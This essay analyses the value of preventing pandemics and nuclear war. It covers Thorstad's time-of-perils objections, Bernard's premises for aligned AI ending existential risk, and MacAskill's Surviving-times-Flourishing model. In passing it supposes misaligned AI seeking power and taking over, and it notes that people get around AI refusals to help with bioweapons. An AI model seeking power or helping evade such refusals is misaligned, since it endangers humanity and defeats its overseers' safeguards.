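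The large multipliers depend on growth starting soon and continuing. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, tests this with a model by Christian Tarsney in which humanity begins to settle the stars in a thousand years and spreads at a tenth of the speed of light. Tarsney compares spending a million dollars to provide 10,000 years of healthy life with spending it to slightly improve humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years. Spending on survival is better if the risk is below 1.34% per century. Thorstad then supposes that settlers take a thousand years to fill each planet before they move on, which slows expansion to half a percent of the speed of light. This lowers the threshold to about 0.145% per century.

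Population might also shrink. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion people are still to be born. If a century at the present scale contains about ten billion lives, those future lives are worth 2v to 3v in total. Cutting risk by 0.1 percentage points would then be worth at most 0.003v, however safe the world became. Thorstad adds that digital minds might keep multiplying even if human populations do not, so the projection is of little use for a future in which AI creates many such minds and they count morally.

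### Does prevention only postpone extinction?

Preventing a pandemic that would cause human extinction this decade still leaves humanity exposed to other risks. If a war or some new weapon ends humanity a century later, preventing the pandemic will have added only a century to humanity's survival. The objection is therefore that, unless later risk is very low, preventing an extinction gives humanity a little more time but not the vast future that supposedly justifies the effort.

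Under a constant extinction risk of r per century, a civilisation saved from extinction this century would last an expected 1/r centuries, counting the current one. That is five centuries at 20%, a hundred at 1% and a thousand at 0.1%. Even at 0.1%, extinction comes eventually with probability 1. Preventing extinction in these models therefore only postpones it, and the value of doing so depends on how long the postponement lasts. Sittler finds that at a risk of 1% per century, half of humanity's expected duration comes from futures lasting 69 centuries or less. Sixty-nine centuries is long by historical standards but far shorter than the billions of years in arguments about astronomical value.

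Thorstad shows that ignoring later risks can greatly inflate the estimated value of reducing existential risk. Bostrom argued in 2013 that if a billion people could live on Earth for a billion years, 10¹⁶ lives would be at stake, so lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. Thorstad objects that this holds only for a cut in the total risk over the billion years, and people today can mainly affect the risk in their own century. If the risk stays at 20% per century, the future protected by a cut of the same size in this century's risk has an expected length of five centuries instead of ten million, and the cut is worth 50 lives. If the risk falls to 0.1% per century after this one, the cut is worth 10,000 lives.

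Thorstad makes a similar point about pandemics. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost-effectiveness of spending $250 billion on biosecurity to remove 1% of the biological risk. At a 2% chance of biological extinction per century, the cost came to 12.5 cents per year of life. But they assumed that, without such an extinction, a population of ten billion would last for a million years. When Thorstad adds other dangers that bring the total risk to 20% per century, and counts only the protection in this century, the cost rises to $250. He estimates that the best global health programmes provide a year of life for about $100.

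If the total risk drops to 0.1% after this century, the same calculation gives $1.25 per year of life, which largely restores the original cost-effectiveness. This result depends on the 2% figure for biological extinction, which is high by most standards. If that figure were one in 10,000 per century, a year of life would cost $250 even with the later fall in total risk. The fall can multiply the value of a biosecurity programme only if the programme itself reduces risk.

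An early transition also weakens the postponement objection because a rescue then only has to last until the danger ends. Suppose a laboratory rule delays a terminal pandemic by 30 years without preventing it. With no transition ahead, the delay is worth 0.3v, so a 0.1% chance of achieving it is worth 0.0003v. If aligned superintelligence arrives in 15 years and can stop the pandemic, the delay is as good as prevention, and the same chance is worth about 0.5v. On this view, funders who expect an early transition should be much more willing to support temporary measures, which they might otherwise dismiss for leaving the underlying danger in place.

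### Whether the best futures become more likely

In the formulas, a civilisation saved this century has the same prospects as any other that survives the century. Grilo (2024) questions this assumption in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* Preventing extinction makes futures of almost no value less likely, but Grilo argues that the futures that become more likely instead are probably only slightly better than those in which humanity dies out soon. The chance of an astronomically good future might hardly increase. If so, multiplying the reduction in extinction risk by the average value of the future greatly overstates the benefit, however large that average is.

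This view has some merit. Large gains are generally less likely than small ones, and the measurable effects of most efforts to do good fade within decades. Prevention may also only delay a disaster by a few years. If a state keeps a dangerous pathogen in a poorly run laboratory, for example, a later leak could cause the same damage as the one that was stopped.

Under Thorstad's formula, Grilo's conclusion requires that prevention this century make the next one more dangerous, by just enough to cancel the benefit. If there are two dangerous centuries, each with a 20% risk, humanity has a 64% chance of reaching safety. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, raises that chance to 65.6%. For it to stay at 64%, the second century's risk would have to rise to about 22%. Delaying a leak until the next century could have that effect, but it is hard to see why a vaccine or a successful arms-control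 treaty would.

A weaker version of the argument is more plausible. The civilisations that prevention saves are the ones that came closest to disaster, and they may be badly governed or already at war. Suppose they face a 40% risk in the second century instead of 20%. Cutting this century's risk by two percentage points then raises the chance of reaching safety by 1.2 points instead of 1.6, and the value of the action falls from 16v to about 12v. It would fall to the 0.1v of the constant-risk model only if fewer than about one in 200 of the saved civilisations reached safety.

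Grilo's general rule that large gains are less likely than small ones fits a world with a long series of obstacles between extinction and the best futures, where passing one obstacle is little evidence of passing the rest. It fits a time of perils much less well. Someone who survives Thorstad's dangerous weekend usually gains decades rather than a few days, because few of the weekend's dangers would remain on Monday. How far to trust the rule therefore depends on how likely the danger is to end.

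### How likely a fall in risk is

As with nuclear war, a fall in risk can account for most of the value of prevention even if the fall is unlikely. In Thorstad's case of two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.1%, even a 1% chance that risk falls this way raises the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk from 0.1v to 0.26v. The constant-risk result therefore holds only for someone who is very confident that the danger will persist.

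In the comments on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an earlier online version of the argument by Thorstad (2022), readers disputed whether such confidence is reasonable. One commenter argued that existential risk must have been low for most of history because humanity has survived so long. If risk is high now, it has already changed once, and the commenter saw no strong reason to expect it to stay high rather than fall back. The commenter therefore thought that putting the chance of a fall below 10% would require positive arguments that the danger will last. Another commenter replied that if risk changes rarely and suddenly, or drifts at random, high risk now should make us expect high risk later. The first commenter accepted that oscillating risk was a serious omission, but still doubted that such general considerations could justify odds of thousands to one against a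 fall.

Sittler gives a different reason to expect the risk to decline. If only a few causes, such as great-power war and pandemics, produce most of the danger, then a civilisation that survives for a thousand centuries has almost certainly dealt with them and should estimate its own risk as low. But part of this decline comes from survivors gradually learning that their world may have been safe all along, so it strengthens the case for prevention less than it seems to. A proportional cut in risk is worth fv whether the risk is always low, because there is little to prevent, or always high, because the future is short. Prevention is worth more than that only if the risk is high now and falls later in the same world.

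New technology could keep producing danger. Sittler uses Bostrom's image of an urn from which humanity draws inventions, some of which could destroy it. If the urn has no bottom, each century brings some new risk, however well people handle the old ones. Even a one in a million chance of extinction per century leaves almost no chance of surviving for a billion years. The urn might eventually be empty, once people have invented everything they can. But if emptying it means drawing 500 dangerous inventions, each with a 1% chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving them all is below 1%.

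Some of Thorstad's readers thought that a constant later risk was too pessimistic. They argued that a civilisation spread over many star systems should be harder to destroy each century, and that richer people would spend more on staying alive. Thorstad replied that humanity can avoid eventual extinction only if the risk keeps falling, and falls fast enough. More precisely, the risks in all future centuries must add up to a finite total. If the risk in century t is 1% divided by t, humanity still dies out eventually with probability 1. If it is 1% divided by t², humanity has about a 98% chance of lasting forever, so if every century is worth v, the future has infinite expected value. The formulas cannot rank actions by their effect on an infinite expected value. Muñoz Morán shows that the expected value stays finite for every growth pattern in the table as long as the risk settles at some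 level above zero.

*High risk, low reward* examines whether greater wisdom, growing wealth or the settlement of space might end the danger without AI. Thorstad finds that none of them would reduce risk as sharply and as early as the formula requires. Space settlement, for example, would protect people from asteroids, but natural risks make up a tiny part of Ord's total, and a deliberately spread pathogen could reach a Martian colony on a supply ship. AI is the remaining proposal, and the only one in which the danger would end within decades.

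## Whether aligned AI would bring lasting safety

An AI that reliably does what people want would not automatically stop a state from launching missiles or a laboratory from leaking a pathogen. For existential risk to fall from 20% to 0.1% per century, as in the running example, someone would have to use the AI to remove nearly all other hazards and keep them from returning.

Carl Shulman, who studies AI and existential risk, thought existential risk would quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. In a 2022 comment included in the EA Forum's *Time of perils* entry, he listed ways this could happen. Cheap and widespread detection, barriers and sterilisation would stop biological threats, wealth would protect people from natural disasters, and countries that stayed out of a nuclear war could survive the nuclear winter. He also expected aligned AI to block misaligned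 AI, and AI police to enforce treaties against wars of mass destruction. *High risk, low reward* describes Bostrom's version, in which AI puts civilisation under a single entity that can manage existential risks.

| Mechanism | Hazards it would mainly remove | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Protective technology | Pandemics, natural disasters, famine after a nuclear war | New weapons improve faster than defences |
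| A single coordinating power | War between states, races to build dangerous AI | Nobody outside can correct its mistakes |
| Agreements that AI systems enforce | Nuclear and biological war, release of misaligned AI | States refuse the monitoring |
| Settlement beyond Earth | Disasters confined to one planet | Pathogens, weapons and hostile AI can travel |

The length of the future depends on the total remaining risk, so the hazard that AI reduces least matters most. Ord estimates the risk from unforeseen human-made dangers at about 1 in 30 this century, the same as from engineered pandemics. If aligned AI removed all other dangers and this risk stayed at 1 in 30 per century, the future would be worth 29v. With a 50% chance of alignment, cutting pre-transition risk by 0.1 percentage points would be worth 0.015v, which is nearly four times its value without a transition but far below the 0.5v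 of the running example.

Space settlement has the same weakness. A commenter on Manuel Del Río Rodríguez's review of Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever* argued that ten or more self-sustaining settlements would make civilisation extremely hard to destroy. If each of ten settlements independently had a 20% chance of destruction per century, the chance of losing all ten in the same century would be about one in ten million. But if there were also a 1% chance per century of something destroying them all, the total risk would be about 1%. The commenter accepted that a hostile AI might be able to do this.

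The astronomer Milan Ćirković has pointed out that a civilisation spread over many light years could have years to prepare before a disaster in one system reached another. But a threat travelling at nearly the speed of light would give far less warning. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* describes a scenario in which someone sends out lethal "super-nanoviruses" at 99.9999% of the speed of light. Settlers 100 light years away would see the launch less than an hour before the viruses arrived.

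War between great powers is harder to prevent with technology than disease is, which is why the list includes treaties or a central power. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some of the groundwork, such as agreements to share power after AI overtakes people, is feasible only if governments begin before AI progress accelerates. A country that already has a decisive lead has little reason to bargain. Diplomats who work on nuclear risk now might therefore raise V_A, the value of the future after an aligned transition, as well as lower p.

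### What would have to be true

In a 2023 report for Rethink Priorities, David Bernard sets out what would have to be true for aligned AI to end the time of perils and make existential risk the overwhelming priority. He identifies four broad claims, which are that existential risk is high now and people can reduce it, that aligned AI would bring it to a persistently low level, that a long, large and good future would follow, and that this future has overwhelming moral weight. He breaks these into 18 premises, but calls the list a brainstorm and doesn't defend a probability for any of them.

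Bernard was thinking mainly of work on AI risk, and the case for funding pandemic prevention doesn't depend on several of his premises: that aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI, that some misaligned AI will seek power, and that it will permanently disempower humanity. If alignment turns out to be easy, the case for alignment research weakens, but a pandemic before the transition would destroy more, because a good transition would almost certainly have followed. Raising *a* from 0.5 to nearly 1 nearly doubles the value of preventing the pandemic.

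Five premises concern the fall in risk itself:

- Aligned AI is capable enough to solve the other existential risks.
- It also prevents anyone from later releasing a dangerous misaligned AI.
- It stays aligned indefinitely, through tampering and through successive versions.
- No bad actor ever controls it.
- No unknown danger destroys humanity first.

Bernard has doubts about all five. Great-power war may be harder to prevent than a supervolcanic eruption, and AI could make it harder still by speeding up arms races. Developers may also have to limit an AI's abilities to keep it aligned, which could leave it too weak to deal with other dangers. On later misaligned systems, he cites *AGI and Lock-In*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman, which suggests that a dominant aligned AI would probably withstand challengers. He considers this speculative and asks which freedoms people would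 have to give up for the protection.

Taken literally, these conditions are stricter than the argument about pandemics and nuclear war requires. In the running example, the prospect of AI raises the value of a fixed cut in risk as long as post-transition risk is below about 11% per century, or roughly 1 in 850 per year. Gamma-ray bursts that no AI can stop are too rare to matter at that level, since Ord puts all natural risks together at about 1 in 10,000 per century. The argument would hold even with an unknown danger of 5% per century, if AI dealt with most of the known ones.

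The probability also depends heavily on how many premises one counts. In a footnote, Bernard supposes that all 18 are necessary and independent. If each has a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is about 1 in 260,000, and if each has a 75% chance, it is 0.56%. He acknowledges that this sort of calculation invites the "multiple stage fallacy", in which someone divides a claim into many steps and forgets that success at one makes success at the next more likely. For the five premises about safety alone, the same method gives 3% if each has a 50% chance and 24% if each has a 75% chance. These five premises are surely not independent, since an AI able to stop every engineered pandemic could probably also stop a weaker rogue AI.

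### Aligned AI without safety

Bernard also describes futures in which aligned AI arrives and the danger continues. AI might speed up economic growth for a while and leave people richer but no safer. Physical limits or the complexity of the risks might prevent even a very capable system from making people safe. AI could help people invent dangerous technologies, especially in bioengineering, faster than anyone learns to manage them. Or humanity might survive this perilous period with AI's help and then face another "great filter", an obstacle that few civilisations get past.

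Some of these failures would lose far more value than others. The table gives illustrative numbers for several of them, again assuming even odds of alignment and no value after misaligned AI or extinction. Without any transition, the same cut is worth 0.004v.

| What follows an aligned transition | Value of that future | Value of a 0.1-point cut now |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of 0.1% per century from then on | 999v | 0.5v |
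| One more century at 20%, then 0.1% | 800v | 0.4v |
| Risk of 0.1%, but each century a 1% chance that it returns to 20% for good | 95v | 0.05v |
| Nine centuries at 0.1%, then one at 20%, repeating | 47v | 0.02v |
| Risk stays at 20% | 4v | 0.002v |
| New technologies raise the risk to 30% | 2.3v | 0.001v |

A second time of perils weakens the argument only slightly if it happens just once. Recurring ones remove about 95% of the value of prevention, even though nine centuries in ten are almost perfectly safe. A small chance that the safeguards permanently break down reduces the value nearly as much, so Bernard's condition about lasting alignment deserves more attention than the one about natural disasters. In both of these cases, prevention is still worth several times more than it would be without AI.

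The row in which risk stays at 20% may understate the value of prevention, because it assumes a 50% chance that misaligned AI would destroy everything. If AI were too weak to make the world safer, it might well be too weak to take over the world. In that case, the cut would keep its original value of 0.004v.

### What the AI would be protecting

Shulman's cheap detectors and barriers might control pandemics without anyone giving up much freedom. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) is much less hopeful. Companies can train AI models to refuse to help with bioweapons, but people find ways around refusals, and at least one competitor will probably train its models badly. The essay's main worry, which would remain even if every refusal worked, is that AI speeds up biology in general. The more people understand biology, the easier it becomes to make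 a pathogen that could kill everyone. If AI packs a century of progress into ten years, a malicious scientist might be able to make one by 2036 with no direct help from AI.

The essay argues that AI could rule out this danger only by controlling all science, with humans no longer taking part. If people stay in charge, some of them can use their growing knowledge to build weapons. If a government controls the AI and the AI controls everyone else, citizens may have little say over their lives except on election day.

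That dilemma is strongest if the goal is zero risk. Reducing the risk from Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 to 0.1% per century would require stopping about 97% of the pandemics that would otherwise end humanity. Police, air filters and early detection might conceivably manage that. But if cheaper tools made attempts a hundred times as common, the defences would have to stop about 99.97%, and the surveillance needed for that could come much closer to the outcome feared in the essay.

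Several readers thought the essay underrated defence. One objected that it assumes AI will accelerate biological research but not the systems for managing that research. Another pointed to software security, where releasing a powerful model carefully gives defenders time to fix the flaws the model can find. A third agreed about software but was more worried about biology, where defenders might have to protect whole ecosystems as well as people. A fourth proposed steering AI towards narrow uses such as pathogen monitoring, which wouldn't solve the problem permanently but could give people a lot more time to find a lasting solution.

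The essay's other point, that "aligned" doesn't specify what the AI should do, is harder to answer. People might ask a superintelligent assistant to work out which instructions would lead to a good world, but they would first have to tell it how to decide, and they might be unable to judge its answer. Bernard's premise about bad actors raises a related problem. An intent-aligned AI, one that follows its developers' goals whatever they are, could serve a terrorist group or a dictator. And if rival states each had an AI aligned with their own government, war between them would still be possible. Someone who estimates a, the chance of a good transition, as only the chance of solving the technical problem will therefore overestimate the value of preventing a catastrophe beforehand.

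### The route Thorstad leaves open

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power. Thorstad doubts this and other routes to safety without AI, partly because he thinks familiar improvements are too small. For example, a country with a twentieth of the world's people already bears a twentieth of the loss from extinction, so even perfect world unity would give it at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction.

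He takes more seriously an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which people spend more on safety as they grow richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. In Aschenbrenner's model, risk is proportional to

Cᵋ / Hᵝ

where C is the output of consumer goods, H is the output of safety measures, and ε and β are constants. Risk falls when β times the growth rate of H exceeds ε times the growth rate of C. Thorstad objects that most of the danger comes from new technology, not consumption, and that countries tend to underinvest in safety because the benefits go to everyone.

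AI could speed up this economic route and bring space settlement forward. But in Aschenbrenner's model, an AI that made both sectors grow ten times as fast would make risk rise or fall ten times as fast, without changing its direction. AI would therefore reduce risk only if it sped up safety work more than everything else, or if it arrived when risk was already falling.

Thorstad doesn't claim to have refuted the idea that AI could bring lasting safety. A footnote in *High risk, low reward* sets it aside because it raises conceptual and empirical questions too difficult for one paper. He gave a similar answer when a reader of the 2022 online version brought it up. He was happy for people to conclude that being right about AI is very important, since the case for reducing existential risk might depend heavily on views about AI.

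Pierson and Gibert have since asked Thorstad about the claim that aligned AI would prevent later catastrophes, in *David Thorstad*, an episode of their bioethics podcast. He said he hadn't taken up the question because nobody had defended the claim in a paper. The longest written version he could find was a forum comment of a paragraph or two, which sounds like Shulman's list. He said he would engage with a substantive argument but didn't want to answer speculation with more speculation.

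He did offer a general objection to the time of perils. People who think technology has made the world dangerous need to explain why risk would fall by four or five orders of magnitude as technology keeps advancing, and why it would never rise again. This is a good objection to claims about billions of years of safety. The running example requires a much smaller fall in risk, since going from 20% to 0.1% is a 200-fold reduction and going from 20% to 11% cuts the risk by less than half.

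Becker's book, as quoted by Del Río Rodríguez, includes Thorstad's blunter remark that to most outsiders, the idea of AI foreseeing and preventing nearly every future risk is "gag-inducingly counterintuitive". Becker also quotes Thorstad's point that surviving for a billion years would require an average extinction risk of at most one in a billion per year. A risk of 0.1% per century, or about 1 in 100,000 per year, is ten thousand times higher.

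Thorstad has also published a paper against the singularity hypothesis, the claim that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is far more intelligent than people. If he is right, AI may never become capable enough to meet Bernard's conditions. But AI might not need to be orders of magnitude more intelligent than a human to monitor treaties and detect new pathogens.

### A one per cent chance of safety

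Suppose there is only a 1% chance that aligned AI cuts risk to 0.1% per century, and that otherwise the 20% risk persists. The future is then worth

0.01 × 999v + 0.99 × 4v = 14v

instead of 4v, and cutting pre-transition risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.014v instead of 0.004v. If half of all transitions end in worthless misaligned AI, leaving a 49% chance that the old risk continues, the future is still worth about 12v.

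The 1% chance of a safe world barely changes the average risk per century, which drops from 20% to 19.8%. A world that certainly faced a 19.8% risk in every century would be worth only 4.05v. The value rises to 14v because the uncertainty is about which kind of world humanity will be in permanently. A dangerous world lasts a few centuries on average and a safe one lasts about a thousand centuries, so the safe world accounts for most of the expected future centuries even though its probability is only 1%.

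| Chance that AI brings safety | Value of the future | Share that comes from the safe outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 4v | 0.02% |
| 0.1% | 5v | 20% |
| 1% | 14v | 72% |
| 10% | 104v | 97% |
| 50% | about 500v | over 99% |

Nobody has a record of earlier civilisations from which to estimate the chance of lasting safety. Shulman thinks humanity is more than 50% likely to reach a robustly safe state, though not only through AI. Thorstad wrote in a 2022 post that, without a specific argument, readers probably shouldn't put even a one in a million chance on risk falling and staying low forever. He told Pierson and Gibert that his conversations with effective altruists tend to end with both sides agreeing that there is little evidence but disagreeing about what to believe without it.

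The assumed level of safety is just as hard to check. A 1% chance of safety would make the future worth 104v if the later risk were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, and about 1,000v if it were 0.001%. Assuming a safer world can therefore fully offset a lower probability of reaching safety. Giving more extreme forms of safety lower probabilities would address this, but nobody knows how quickly the probabilities should fall. Bernard adds that a case resting on chances below 1% may require a decision theory that many people find fanatical.

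Thorstad combines this doubt with others. In October 2025 he told the podcast host Jacob Haimes that he was writing a book, *Beyond Longtermism*, that would combine many fairly ordinary objections instead of relying on one fatal flaw. An astronomical estimate might still be astronomical after a hundredfold discount for doubts about AI, but it might not be after several such discounts. Much smaller discounts would matter in the running example, because its safe future is only about 250 times as valuable as its dangerous one.

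A 1% chance of safety still seems low, because the argument depends on only some of Bernard's premises and still works if several of them partly fail. Five independent premises with a 40% chance each would give 1%, and people routinely insure their homes against less likely disasters. With a 1% chance of safety and even odds of misaligned AI, the prospect of a transition makes a quick project that prevents a pandemic or war this year about three times as valuable. For a project that would otherwise protect people for 50 years, a transition in 15 years almost exactly cancels that gain, because the project then has only about a third as much danger to prevent.

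## How good the future is likely to be if humanity survives

In the running example, every century after an aligned transition has the same value, v, as a century of human life today. Lasting safety would make the future long, but a safe civilisation could still stay small, mistreat most of its members or spend its resources on things that hardly matter. If surviving civilisations usually achieve only a small part of the value they could, a pandemic or nuclear war would destroy far less value than the best possible future would contain.

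In *Better Futures*, a series of essays for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) splits the value of the future into two factors. Surviving (S) is the chance that humanity gets through this century without an existential catastrophe. Flourishing (F) is the expected value of the future if humanity does survive, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. He estimates S at roughly 80% or more and F at roughly 10% or less.

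### Surviving times Flourishing

MacAskill (2026), in *Supplement*, gives the derivation, which he wrote with the economist Philip Trammell. It starts by splitting the expected value of the future in two:

P(survival) × E[value if humanity survives] + P(catastrophe) × E[value after a catastrophe]

MacAskill and Trammell then fix the scale. Extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1, where "best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of the outcomes one thinks possible. They count as a catastrophe anything this century that all but guarantees a future within 0.1 percentage points of zero. A pandemic that kills everyone qualifies, and so does a takeover by AI with worthless goals. The second term is then close to zero, which leaves

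S × F.

Humanity also has to survive later centuries, and MacAskill and Trammell assume that nobody today can change the chance that it will. That chance multiplies the value of every option equally, so it doesn't affect their ranking. They therefore leave it out, and F becomes the value of a future in which humanity survives both now and later. But an estimate of how much a rescue is worth has to include that chance. If humanity has a 50% chance of lasting safety after this century, a percentage point of survival is worth half the value given by S × F.

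Raising S by d adds d × F, whatever the starting level of S. One extra percentage point of survival therefore adds 0.5% of the value of the best feasible future if Flourishing is 50%, 0.1% if it is 10%, and 0.01% if it is 1%.

If alignment has a 50% chance of succeeding, cutting pre-transition risk by 0.1 percentage points raises S by only 0.05 percentage points. The table gives the value of that cut as a share of the best feasible future and in centuries of present-day life, assuming lasting safety follows.

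| Flourishing | Share of the best feasible future | If that future is worth 999v | If it is worth 999,000v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.025% | 0.25v | 250v |
| 10% | 0.005% | 0.05v | 50v |
| 1% | 0.0005% | 0.005v | 5v |

The third column takes the running example's 999v as the value of the best feasible future. At 1% Flourishing, the cut is then worth 0.005v, barely more than the 0.004v it is worth with no transition. The last column assumes that the best feasible future is a thousand times better, which is modest for a civilisation that could settle other stars. The cut is then worth 5v even at 1% Flourishing, ten times the 0.5v in the running example.

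So low Flourishing is a serious objection to estimates that count the largest possible future, such as Bostrom's 10³⁸ potential lives per century, as lost in a catastrophe, but a much weaker one to estimates based on how long life as it is now might continue. Fin Moorhouse, who wrote two of the essays with MacAskill, cautioned in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that a future with a tiny fraction of the best feasible value need not be barren. Our own world with all the harm and pain removed might be such a future.

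Low Flourishing does more to lower prevention's rank. If S is 80% and F is 10%, eliminating all existential risk this century would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible future. Raising Flourishing to 100% would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising it from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk. In Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill warns that the argument fails for people who think doom is very likely. If the chance of an AI takeover is 50%, S is at most 50%. At S = 50%, the ratio falls from 36 to 9, and if F is also 50%, the two problems are equally large.

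MacAskill guesses that work on Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival, but also 10 to 100 times less tractable. A foundation can buy protective equipment on its own, whereas rules about space or the rights of digital minds usually require governments to agree. MacAskill doesn't conclude that pandemic funders should change fields, and he thinks that if the case for working on Flourishing fails, it is probably because the work isn't tractable enough.

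### Why survivors might miss most of the value

One future is twice as good as another if a coin toss between the better one and extinction is as good as the worse one for certain. Flourishing of 10% therefore means that humanity's prospects, given survival, are as good as a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction.

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live very happily, free to do almost anything that harms nobody else. There is no war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. Moorhouse and MacAskill think intuition is mistaken in strongly favouring a guarantee of this world over a gamble with a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction.

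Part of their case is that about 20 billion galaxies are within humanity's eventual reach. If value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and stopped there would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future. By MacAskill and Trammell's 0.1-point rule, such a society would count as an existential catastrophe. Classifying it as survival instead would raise S and lower F, leaving their product about the same. But the rule makes their S lower than the chance of avoiding extinction and AI takeover, which is what most readers will take "80%" to mean.

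The other part is what people do with the resources. A civilisation that filled a galaxy with minds in constant bliss could be close to ideal if only conscious experience matters, but nearly worthless if friendship, knowledge and achievement matter too. A future's value could also depend on whether a huge population of modestly happy beings is better than a small population of ecstatic ones, or whether people may own digital minds that enjoy serving them. Today most moral views recommend the same things, such as better health and less poverty, because these help with almost any goal. A civilisation that could design its own inhabitants would have to choose between the views, and any choice would risk a bad outcome according to at least one of them.

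If the value of the future is the product of several factors, a single wrong choice can lose most of that value. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with a toy model of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, so the product averages 0.5⁵, or about 0.031. A future at the 99.9th percentile has a value of 0.48. If that is the best feasible future, Flourishing in this model is 0.031/0.48, or about 6.5%.

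The assumption of independence matters as much as the number of factors. If all five factors always took the same value, perhaps because one competent process settled every question, the average product would be 1/6 instead of 1/32. Moorhouse points out that correlation raises the expected value even if no factor improves on average. It seems plausible that the factors are correlated, since a society that reasons well about digital minds probably reasons well about population too.

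*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that multiplying factors between 0 and 1 can never produce a future worse than extinction, such as one in which settlers spread suffering wildlife across the universe. If 5% of surviving futures were as bad as the best feasible one is good, they would lower Flourishing by five percentage points, half of MacAskill's 10% figure. MacAskill and Trammell assume that Flourishing stays positive.

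### Whether people would steer towards the best futures

Few of the ways to shape metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers aim to build them. People might likewise aim for the best future and reach it, even if it is a very small target. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) sets out the arguments about this. MacAskill's estimate of Flourishing was below 1% in his earlier book *What We Owe The Future*. Some of these arguments raised it to nearly 10%, and further work on them lowered it to between 5% and 10%.

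One hopeful argument is that superintelligent advisers will correct the factual mistakes and bad reasoning behind much moral disagreement. Another is that people who become millions of times richer will soon run out of things to buy for themselves and spend the rest on doing good. MacAskill and Moorhouse give both some weight. But a ruler can choose advisers who never question the ruler's basic values, as politicians do now, and people's selfish or ideological wants, such as a longer life or more temples, can be endless. Billionaires now give away around $50 billion a year, which is only about 6% of their income if their roughly $16 trillion in wealth earns 5% a year.

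They are more optimistic about trade. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority want to fill the universe with as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted. This requires some people with good values to hold some power. A dictatorship, or a majority that bans what the minority wants, could prevent the bargain. Someone could also extort concessions by threatening to create things that others find terrible. And two groups that both want every galaxy, for different purposes, would have little to trade.

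Bostrom has suggested a far more optimistic view, in which many civilisations that are good enough to begin with "asymptote to the optimal track". A society might slowly correct its errors once it is wise enough to look for them. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Guive Assadi, Forethought, 2026) uses the term Dichotomy for the claim that futures fall into two clusters, one near zero in value and the other very good. If Dichotomy is true and nearly all survivors reach the good cluster, Flourishing might be 90%. Cutting pre-transition risk by 0.1 percentage points would then be worth 0.045% of the best feasible future, nine times as much as if Flourishing were 10%.

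MacAskill and Assadi's main counterexample is an immortal dictator. Living forever would not force the dictator to discover what is good, or to care about it afterwards. A dictator who expected moral arguments to be persuasive could avoid hearing them. MacAskill and Assadi also expect different groups to control different parts of space. If some groups use their share well and others waste theirs, the total value could fall anywhere between the two clusters.

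Some readers of the forum version, *Against Maxipok*, thought this argument targeted too strong a claim. One preferred a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most permanent mistakes people could make this century would destroy over 90% of the future's value and so count as existential catastrophes themselves. Another argued that people who sincerely want to do whatever is best will tend to agree once they pool their evidence, and that dividing space could support Dichotomy. If thousands of groups develop independently, their successes and failures average out, and the total value depends mainly on whether humanity survives long enough to divide space. That seems right for many independent groups, but much less so if three or four powers take everything.

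Even if differences between groups average out, the average may be low. If only one group in ten uses its resources well, the total may be very predictable but still only about 10% of the best feasible value. Defending a Flourishing of 90% requires a reason to think that most groups would converge on good values.

*How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and finm, 2025; "finm" is Moorhouse's username) summarised the case for a small target. Carl Shulman then made a different objection. He argued that if the value of the future is the product of very many fragile factors, people who fix one will still get the others wrong. With a hundred factors like those in the toy model, the average future would be worth about 10⁻³⁰, and perfecting one factor would only double that. Shulman concluded that nearly all the value lies in worlds where people systematically get things right, and that the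 best thing to do is to stop a catastrophe from disrupting those worlds.

MacAskill replied that if there are five factors rather than a hundred, someone might fix the last one a society has wrong. But he agreed that worlds where people converge on good values deserve more weight. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Flourishing is 90% and a 90% chance that it is 1%. The average is 9.9%, within MacAskill's range, and the convergent worlds account for 91% of it. An estimate of 10% therefore doesn't imply that every future is mediocre. Only the average matters to a pandemic funder if the danger is equally high in both kinds of world.

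### Which worlds a rescue saves

The future may not be good if humanity survives only because someone prevented a catastrophe. Civilisations saved in this way may face more danger than average later on and make poorer use of their survival. In *Which World Gets Saved*, Trammell (2018) gives the example of someone who averts a nuclear war and may thereby have saved a world disposed to violence.

MacAskill and Trammell illustrate this with two equally likely kinds of world. In a well-run world, Flourishing is 19% and the risk of existential catastrophe is 2%. In a badly run world, Flourishing is 1% and the risk is 38%. The averages are 10% and 20%. Now suppose someone learns that a catastrophe would have happened without their intervention. By Bayes' rule, the chance that they live in the badly run world is

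(0.5 × 38%) / (0.5 × 38% + 0.5 × 2%) = 95%.

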